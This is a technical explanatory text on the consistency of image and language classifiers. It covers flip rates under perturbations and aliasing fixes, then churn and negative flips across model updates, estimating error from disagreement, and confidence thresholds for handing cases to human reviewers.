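The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, in percent. An accurate network tends to have a low mCE because it makes fewer errors on all images, so the relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

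ImageNet-P measures perturbation robustness. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames, each made from one ImageNet photograph with one of ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain that comes from the randomness of light), motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before it. A translated image, for example, slides sideways by one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of these steps at which the label changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, in which the label changes $F_1, \dots, F_m$ times,

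$$\text{FP} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m(n-1)}$$

In the noise sequences, each frame after the first is the original image with fresh noise added, so the evaluator compares it with the clean first frame rather than with the frame before it.

Flip probability penalizes flicker more when it compares neighboring frames, and lasting changes more when it compares each later frame with the first. For example, if the labels along a sequence are dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, the label changes in two of the four steps between neighbors, which gives a flip probability of 0.5. Only one of the four later frames differs from the first, which gives 0.25. For the labels dog, dog, cat, cat, cat, the flip probability is 0.25 between neighbors and 0.75 against the first frame.

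The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations, again in percent. AlexNet's flip probability ranged from 4.9% for brightness to 30.1% for shot noise, so an extra percentage point of flips under brightness raises the mFR about six times as much as an extra point under shot noise.

The top-5 distance applies the same idea to a classifier that shows its five most likely classes. Let $r_i$ be the new rank of the class that was in place $i$, with every rank below fifth counted as 6. The formula of Hendrycks and Dietterich then reduces to

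$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} |i - r_i|$$

Swapping the top two classes gives a distance of 2, and replacing the fifth class with a new one gives a distance of 1. The evaluator averages the distances over all steps and divides the result by AlexNet's average. The mean of this ratio over the perturbations is the mT5D.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
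| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

More accurate networks generally flipped their predictions less, but even the good ones of that time flipped them often. ResNet-50's mean flip rate (mFR) of 58.0 corresponds to an average flip probability of 7.9%. ResNet-18 changed its label at 15.6% of the steps in the scale sequences, or nearly five times in 30 steps.

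Corruption robustness and consistency did not always improve together. ResNet-50 had a much lower mean corruption error than VGG-19 but almost the same mean top-5 distance. Batch normalization worsened VGG-19's top-5 distance but slightly improved its flip rate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's statement that it made the network less robust to perturbations holds only for the first measure.

### Flip rates of recent models

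Recent studies use other perturbations, so their flip rates aren't directly comparable with those on ImageNet-P. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) presents a way to compress vision transformers. In its tests, the uncompressed ViT-Base changed its label for 4.7% of images after a rotation and 1.1% after mirroring. Mild compression barely changed these rates, but the heaviest raised them to 45.3% and 34.6%. A developer who compresses a network to run on a small device should therefore retest its consistency.

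*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, so each answer works like a classifier's label. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer in 6.2% of the tests that shifted the image and 12.2% of those that rotated it. The table sorts the shift tests by whether the answer was right.

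| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 16,538 | 694 |
| Wrong before | 618 | 10,094 |

Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, because almost as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An accuracy test on the shifted images would have missed nearly all the instability. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports a similar result for models that locate buttons and other elements on a screen. Changing the visual style altered whether the prediction was right in 14.9% of cases, but 378 predictions became wrong and 320 became right, so overall accuracy did not change significantly.

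Larger models were not more consistent in tests by Wani and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 47% with the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 53% with the 12-billion-parameter version, but the share of images for which at least one perturbation changed the answer also rose, from 47% to 67%. Some perturbations wrote a misleading answer onto the image, and larger models may follow such text more readily, so the comparison doesn't measure only the effect of harmless changes.

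### Why labels flip

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proves that a change to the input can flip the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the two highest. Some flips come from near-ties, such as top logits of 2.1 and 2.0, where a tiny movement is enough.

Some label changes come from surprisingly large shifts in the predicted probabilities. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted or resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, a difference that people cannot see. When they cropped the photographs as in training, three common networks changed their labels 5% to 14% of the time. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, one version of ResNet-50 changed its label 29% of the time, and the probability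 of its top class moved by 0.09 on average.

Convolution should in principle prevent this. A convolutional layer applies the same detector at every position, so when the image moves, the responses move with it. But networks also downsample, which means they keep only some of the responses to save computation, and a shift changes which ones they keep. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each group:

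1. The signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 splits into the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The largest values are 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. Shifted by one place, the signal becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The largest values are now 1, 1, 1, 1.

Shifting a signal before downsampling can make a pattern disappear from the output, an effect signal engineers call aliasing. A deep network downsamples many times, and the downsampling factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a total factor of 60 for the network InceptionResNetV2, so its architecture guarantees the same output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

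A network might still learn to ignore shifts, since developers usually train it on randomly placed crops. Azulay and Weiss found that it learns this mainly for images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to center their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terrier photos are close-ups with the face in the middle of the frame. The chance that a shift changed the prediction was close to zero for the images most similar to the training photos and close to 30% for the least similar. Predictions are therefore likely to be least consistent on unfamiliar inputs, where calibration also tends to fail.

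Vision transformers have a similar weakness, because a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe them as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, but large-scale pretraining may compensate for this. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, kept the same label for 97.6% of images after a random one-pixel shift, compared with 94.5% for ResNet-50. Testing a single random shift understates how many images are vulnerable, because at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's label for 6.55% of the images.

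### Flips in natural video

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, looked for changes in predictions between nearby video frames instead of altering images. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds on each side. Four people reviewed the frames and removed those that looked different from the chosen one, for example because of fast motion or blur. A classifier got credit for a video only if it labeled every remaining frame correctly.

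By this standard, the median accuracy of the classifiers dropped by 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. The best network on the first dataset classified 84.8% of single frames correctly but only 70.2% of full sets. Without the human review, its drop would have been 1.8 points larger, so visible changes explain little of the drop. Training on artificial noise, blur or compression did not substantially reduce the drop, which suggests that success on artificial perturbations may not carry over to video.

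These figures overstate how often a label changes between frames, because one bad frame out of about 20 counts as a failure. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which used a less strict measure, found a drop of only about 3 points. The stricter measure is more relevant to a car that brakes on a single frame, and the less strict one to a program that tags holiday videos, since it can average over many frames.

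Without human review, it is hard to tell flicker in a classifier's labels from real change in the scene. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) covers programs that label every pixel in drone video. With one program, 30.3% of pixels changed label between sampled frames, and 26.2% still did after correction for the camera's motion.

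### Blurring before downsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second value, and blurs the signal between them. In the example above, the outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, which are much closer to each other than the outputs without the blur.

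Adding this blur to ResNet-50 lowered its average flip probability on ImageNet-P from 7.9% to 6.9% and its mean flip rate (mFR) from 58.0 to 51.2. Predictions also became more stable under perturbations other than shifts, such as noise. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information.

The blur only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss found that networks with the blur still changed their label about 15% of the time when a shrunken photograph was shifted by one pixel. One reason is that later layers apply thresholds, which can bring back sharp differences between the original and shifted versions. In their example, blurring and downsampling turn a signal into 0, 4, 4, 0 and its shifted copy into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sum to 8, but after a threshold removes all values up to 5, the first sums to 0 and the second to 6.

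Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a whole vision transformer to avoid aliasing, including in its thresholds. The share of predicted labels that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%. The design needs more computation. This test also used cyclic shifts, which a real camera never produces because pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other.

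Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and select which part of the image it receives. Their method scores every possible crop with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Two slightly shifted photographs have most of their crops in common, so the same crop usually scores highest in both, and the network then receives identical pixels. Even with a formula made of random numbers, the method reduced the share of images for which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label from 6.55% to 1.32%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

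### Training for consistency

A consistency loss penalizes a network during training for treating two copies of an image differently. If $x'$ is an altered copy of $x$, a typical version is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is zero when both copies receive the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If the network gives vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for a brighter copy, the sum in the second term is 0.21. AugMix, a training method, compares an image with two altered copies in a similar way.

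Results of training for consistency vary widely. Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly retrained a ResNet-50 to give noisy images the same probabilities as clean ones, and its mean flip rate (mFR) fell only from 58 to 57. They had more success with an existing network trained to produce similar logits for an image and an adversarially altered copy. Its flips fell by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, although attackers had already found ways around this defense.

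The largest improvement came from *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), in which a teacher network labeled unaltered photographs and a student network learned to reproduce those labels on altered copies. The mFR of EfficientNet-L2 fell from 23.7 to 12.2, and the lower score probably corresponds to an average flip probability of about 2%. The method also used 300 million extra photographs and raised accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the drop in mFR came from requiring consistent labels.

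Developers can also apply the idea to a network's internal features. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary edits such as compression and brightness adjustments noticeably changed the features of six widely used image encoders from OpenAI and Meta. They retrained encoders with one penalty for such changes and another for losing useful information. Many classifiers may rely on the same encoder, so repairing it could help all of them.

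### Smoothing over video frames

In video, a system can combine the current frame with earlier ones. The simplest method is an exponential moving average, which Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, use as their starting point. With $z_t$ for the network's output at frame $t$ and $\tilde{z}_t$ for the smoothed output,

$$\tilde{z}_t = \beta z_t + (1-\beta)\,\tilde{z}_{t-1}$$

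A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to earlier frames. Suppose a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 when it recognizes one and 0 otherwise, and the system changes its label once the smoothed probability passes 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single false detection raises the smoothed probability only to 0.1, so the label doesn't change. But when a pedestrian appears, the smoothed probability is 0.47 after six frames and passes 0.5 only at the seventh. At ten frames per second, smoothing delays the label by 0.6 seconds, half of the 1.2 seconds that remained in Tempe once the system had placed the pedestrian in the car's path.

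A filter that suppresses six false frames in a row also delays its response to a real change by six frames, because it cannot tell the two apart. Dutson and colleagues reduce this problem with a small extra network that compares the current and previous frames and sets $\beta$ separately for each value, so the filter can smooth less where the scene has changed. In a test on image enhancement, this cut the variation between frames by up to about 35% while slightly improving quality. Their other tests covered removing noise, estimating depth and labeling pixels, so the size of the benefit for whole-image labels is uncertain.

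The extra network's training loss is its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the change in its predictions between neighboring frames. Moving one correct prediction away from the truth increases the error and can bring that prediction closer to at most two neighbors. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the reduced change between frames cannot offset the added error, so a network that is always right cannot lower its loss by changing its predictions. If $\lambda$ is larger than the number of frames minus one, the network gets the lowest loss by repeating its first prediction for the whole video, whatever happens in the scene.

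### Consistent but wrong

The main limit of consistency as a safety measure is that a classifier can be consistent and still wrong. A classifier that labels every image "dog" has a flip probability of 0 on every sequence, but on ImageNet, with its 1,000 equally common classes, it is wrong 99.9% of the time. Consistency losses create a milder form of the same problem. Xie, Luong and colleagues observed that when a network has to agree with its own predictions early in training, it drifts toward spreading its probability evenly over the classes, which keeps it from becoming accurate.

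Ranking real models by flip rate alone can also mislead. Of the eight models that Wani and colleagues tested, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters was the most consistent, with at least one perturbation changing its answer for only 20% of images. It was also the least accurate, scoring 33% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%.

A flip rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. One way to combine them is to report the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly both before and after the change. For Qwen3-VL-2B in the shift tests above, this share is 59.2%. The share cannot exceed accuracy, so a constant classifier scores close to zero.

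The perturbations must also preserve the information the task depends on. A dog is still recognizable after a slight blur, but the same blur may erase the ragged border that distinguishes a malignant mole from a benign one. If a skin lesion classifier kept both its label and its confidence after such a blur, its output would not reflect the lost evidence. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should not affect the label, as the human reviewers did for the video frames.

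## Consistency across retraining and model updates

A classifier's label for an unchanged input can also flip when its developer retrains it. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, and many sets of weights fit the examples about equally well. Two runs therefore usually produce different networks, which mostly agree on easy cases but can disagree on hard ones. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their initial weights. Both labeled 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If each network was right on half of those disagreements, as Yan and colleagues assume, replacing one with the other would turn 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without changing the overall accuracy.

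### Churn, negative flips and predictive multiplicity

Churn is the share of inputs whose label changes when model B replaces model A:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_A(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_B(x_i)\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Churn can be low or high even when two models have similar accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%. Churn is only 1% if the new model fixes one case in 100 and changes nothing else, but it is 19% if the two models never err on the same case.

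A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among all cases:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\bigr]$$

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85% by fixing 10% of cases and breaking 5%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
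|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Old model wrong | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The negative flip rate is 5%, so a third of the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right. An update that fixed 5% of cases and broke none would give the same accuracy. Churn is at least 15%, and higher if the two models give different wrong labels to some of the cases they both get wrong.

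Some studies divide by a different total. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the cases that the old model got right, which would give 5/80, or 6.25%. Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models erred independently. Here the expected rate is 80% × 15% = 12%, so the relative rate is 5%/12%, or about 42%.

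Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same case. The models that a developer could reasonably have deployed are often called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event. A common measure of multiplicity is ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree.

The rate of conflicting predictions depends heavily on which models are compared. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), which covers software that predicts what type of cell a developing cell will become, found that 24 versions of one algorithm conflicted on 3.8% of cells. The rate was 17.3% for 24 versions drawn from two algorithms. In work on predicting reoffending, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between the models'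 predictions matters more than the number of models, and that multiplicity may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

### What a better model can break

Negative flips matter for safety because people and software adapt to the old model's errors. Suppose a clinic knows that its classifier often misses melanomas on dark skin, so a doctor checks every photograph of dark skin. A new version makes fewer mistakes overall but misses some melanomas on light skin that the old one caught. The doctor still checks only the photographs of dark skin, so more cancers may go untreated than before the update.

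Users also adapt to a model when they have no written rules. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) describes how people learn which cases a model usually gets right and rely on it there. Negative flips occur in cases the old model got right, so they are likely to affect people who have stopped checking the predictions.

Multiplicity also raises a question of fairness. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that with any single medical model, some patients receive a diagnosis that depends on the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. Fixing the seed makes the diagnosis repeatable, but it is still arbitrary. Chance also affects which people end up in the training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies this source separately because the developer doesn't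 control it. It is less clear how often such differences change what happens to someone. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research has documented conflicting model outputs but has generally not tested whether they change the decisions of the people who see them.

A developer can find many of the unstable cases before any update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained small networks on income, credit and mortgage data, and measured ambiguity across runs with different seeds. They then simulated updates by training one model on part of the data and another on all of it.

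| Data | Ambiguity across seeds | Churn, 95% of data to all | Churn, half of data to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

In the small updates, 73% to 85% of the cases that changed label were already unstable across random seeds. In the large updates, the share was 58% for income and 47% for credit. The 68% reported for mortgages seems inconsistent with the table, which shows only half as many unstable cases as changed labels. Retraining a model several times therefore helps predict which labels a small update will change, but it misses many of the changes caused by a large amount of new data.

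### Training the new model to keep right answers

Copying the old model would prevent every negative flip, but it would also prevent any improvement. Positive-congruent training, the subject of the paper by Yan and colleagues, tries to lower the error rate and the negative flip rate together. Their main method, focal distillation, builds on ordinary distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce an old network's outputs. With $z$ for the logits, the loss on an image $x$ of class $y$ is

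$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \bigl(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x]\bigr)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x) - z_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second penalizes differences between the new and old logits, more heavily on images that the old model got right. With the usual settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, those images count six times as much as the others. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary distillation.

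Yan and colleagues first tested the simplest kind of update, training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet twice. The network from the first run had an error rate of 30.2%.

| Training of the new network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.90% |
| Distillation only on images the old model got right | 31.5% | 5.25% |
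| Focal distillation, $\beta = 5$ | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| Focal distillation, $\beta = 20$ | 33.6% | 6.94% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and barely changed the error rate. The weight must be set carefully, because $\beta = 20$ did worse than no treatment on both measures. Leaving out the images that the old model got wrong also made the results worse. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behavior from all the images to reproduce its right answers.

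But a network that imitates the old one on all images also learns some of its mistakes, which reduces the benefit of switching to a better network. When a DenseNet-161 replaced the ResNet-18 without focal distillation, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 22.9%, with a negative flip rate of 4.0%, and the update corrected 11.4% of the images. With focal distillation, the error rate was 23.8% and the negative flip rate 2.6%, but the update corrected only 9.0%. Focal distillation thus prevented 1.5 points of new errors but also 2.4 points of corrections. A hospital whose staff know the old model well might accept that trade, but someone installing the classifier for the first time would have no reason to.

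The method also helps less when the new model must learn new classes. When the old network was trained on 500 ImageNet classes and the new one on all 1,000, focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate on the original classes only from 8.1% to 7.1%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes this to small margins, which let a slight shift in the boundary between two classes make a correct prediction wrong. Its remedy preserves the margins of the old classes but may make the network learn the new ones less well.

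### Averaging many models or keeping two

Ensembles reduced negative flips the most in these tests. Yan and colleagues trained two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18s, and replacing one with the other gave a negative flip rate of 1.70%. Part of the benefit came from higher accuracy, since each ensemble had an error rate of about 26%, but the relative negative flip rate also fell, from 30% to 9%. As the ensembles grew, the negative flip rate kept falling after accuracy had leveled off.

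Averaging models' predictions cancels much of the randomness in each training run, so two large ensembles produce nearly the same average. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that, for several common methods of training models that predict numbers, the expected squared difference between two independently trained models' predictions goes to zero as the number of combined models or the size of the model grows. A classifier's label can still change between training runs when two classes are nearly tied, even if its scores barely change.

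An ensemble of 16 networks takes a lot of compute, and the old model has to be an ensemble as well. Adam and colleagues point out that this rules the method out for a single model already in use. They propose running the old model alongside the new one. In the simplest version, the system uses the new model's answer if the new model is more confident, and the old model's answer otherwise. This rule cannot cause more negative flips than using the new model alone, because when the old model is right, the system errs only if it picks a wrong answer from the new model.

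Adam and colleagues also prove that the rule doesn't lower accuracy if the new model and the combined system are perfectly calibrated. Average confidence then equals accuracy, and choosing the higher of two confidences can't lower the average. Without calibration, the guarantee fails, and an overconfident old network may override a newer, underconfident one and bring back mistakes that the update had fixed. This risk is realistic because Hekler and colleagues found that several newer image networks are underconfident.

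The negative flip rate is also useful for updates that teach a model to abstain. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a flip is harmful when the model declines a question it used to answer correctly. The method sets its threshold for declining based on how many correct answers the model would lose on held-out images.

### Finding the cases likely to flip

Another option is to find the cases at risk and send only those to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested this on updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the listed answer, "blue whale," to "howler monkey." On one set of programming tasks, the old models had solved 43 to 125 tasks, and each of five updates broke 10 to 17 of those.

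The best signal for predicting negative flips varied by task. For multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, it was the new model's confidence. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer helped more often. Combining several such comparisons rarely beat the best single one. A developer would therefore need labeled examples from the task to choose a signal for each update.

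Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine agreement across models with stability under small changes to the input. Their measure applies to two-class tasks. Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that model $k$ of $M$ gives to one of the classes, let $\bar{f}(x)$ be the average over the models, and let $v_1, \dots, v_S$ be slightly altered copies of $x$. The consistency score is

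$$c(x) = \left|\bar{f}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bigl|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\bigr|$$

The first term, the ensemble margin, is how far the models' average probability is from 0.5. The second is the average change in a model's probability when the input changes slightly. If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the ensemble margin is 0.3. The score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 if small input changes move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, and 0.3 − 0.20 = 0.10 if they move them by 0.20. The system sends low-scoring cases to a person.

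Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of each of several language models, using different seeds and keeping only versions with similar accuracy. In one task, BERT models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. An ensemble of all 100 versions was wrong on about 17% of the pairs. The researchers set the threshold for human review so that at most about a third of the pairs went to a person. About 40% of a single model's errors still went unreviewed, compared with about 25% for an ensemble of three and about 15% for the full ensemble. An ensemble of ten achieved most of the improvement.

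The score was also better than the ensemble margin or local variability alone at predicting which cases the 100 models would disagree on. But Banerjee and colleagues were not looking for the best rule for catching errors, so it's unclear how many more errors the score catches than the ensemble's ordinary confidence does. They also stress that models can agree and all be wrong.

### Estimating error from disagreement

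Disagreement between training runs can also show how accurate a classifier is on data without labels. Consider a group of inputs for which a share $v_k$ of all possible runs votes for class $k$, and let $r_k$ be the share of these inputs that really belong to class $k$. Two independent runs both choose class $k$ with probability $v_k^2$, so their expected disagreement is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k v_k^2$$

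A single run is right when its vote matches the correct class, so its expected error is

$$E = 1 - \sum_k v_k r_k$$

If the vote shares match the true frequencies, $r_k = v_k$ for every class, so $D = E$. For two classes with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, $D$ and $E$ both equal 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. $E$ is the error of one run chosen at random, whereas a majority vote would be wrong on only 20% of these inputs.

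The condition $r_k = v_k$ means that the vote shares are calibrated probabilities. When the votes are overconfident, the disagreement underestimates the error. For example, if every run votes for the first class and that class is correct for 80% of the inputs, the disagreement is 0, but the error is 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 0.2.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proved this link and tested it on real networks. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found that networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as they err. Jiang and colleagues showed that the two rates nearly match even when the networks are trained on the same data. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

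| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the data only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Training runs on the same data agreed slightly too often, so disagreement understated the error by about 3 points. The votes were also less well calibrated in those runs, as the theory predicts. Disagreement between two networks tracked small differences in error between training settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A developer needs only one extra training run and unlabeled data for this check.

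Disagreement between retrained models is most useful for estimating error when the data have changed and nobody has labeled the new inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested this with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training on one style and testing on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

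### When the runs share a mistake

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. The match between disagreement and error depends on calibration on the new data, and a developer needs labels from those data to check that calibration. A developer who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the objection.

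Assuming calibration without checking it is risky, because calibration gets worse where the error estimate matters most. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As they included images on which the networks disagreed more, three measures of calibration error rose on both test sets, and they were higher overall on CINIC-10. Yet the gap between disagreement and actual error leveled off. Disagreement may therefore estimate error better in practice than the theory can explain, but a developer can't rely on it without a guarantee.

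A larger test supports both the method and the objection. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One was a later method that predicts accuracy from agreement between models. The table shows the rank correlation between this method's predictions and the true accuracies, where 1 means it put the models in the right order.

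| Test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.991 |
| FMoW (satellite images from other times and regions) | 0.859 |
| CelebA (photographs of blond men) | 0.162 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of women with disease) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from other hospitals) | −0.637 |

The correlation exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, which made agreement one of the four best methods. But the correlation was negative on the two medical datasets, so a hospital that used agreement to choose a model could end up with one of the least accurate.

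Shared errors are a likely reason for some of these failures. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women. According to Yu and colleagues, models learn this association and confidently label blond men as not blond. Retraining with another seed doesn't remove the association from the data, so the runs agree on the same wrong answer. *Wrong Together* (2026) measured a similar effect in programs that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. The programs shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and disagreement between them cannot reveal this shared error.

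Training for consistency can create the same problem. In Yan and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, focal distillation cut the share of images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly from 12.8% to 4.5%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. A developer who uses distillation to reduce negative flips therefore can't treat agreement with the old model as evidence of accuracy, and has to train separate networks without distillation to estimate the error.

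## Using confidence to hand doubtful cases to a person

A system that passes doubtful cases to a person needs a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful enough. Suppose a wrong answer costs $E$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, acting on its label costs $(1-p)E$ on average. Acting is cheaper than a review when

$$(1-p)\,E < R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

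With $E = 20$ and $R = 1$, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.95. This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 according to the literature review in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026).

The rule requires the true probability, but the system has only the classifier's confidence. If the two differ, the system can decide a case it should hand to a person, or hand over a case it should decide itself.

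| Confidence | Actually right | What the system does | Expected cost of acting | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 96% | Acts | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 85% | Acts | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 99% | Asks for a review | 0.2 | 1 |

Overconfidence triples the cost in the second row, and underconfidence wastes a review in the third. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argue that researchers have neglected underconfidence, which burdens experts with cases the classifier already got right.

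Because reviewers also get a share $h$ of the referred cases wrong, a review costs $R + hE$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - R/E - h$. A 2% error rate lowers it from 0.95 to 0.93. The threshold can also differ between labels. If a missed melanoma costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5, the system should accept "benign" only above 0.99 and "malignant" only above 0.80.

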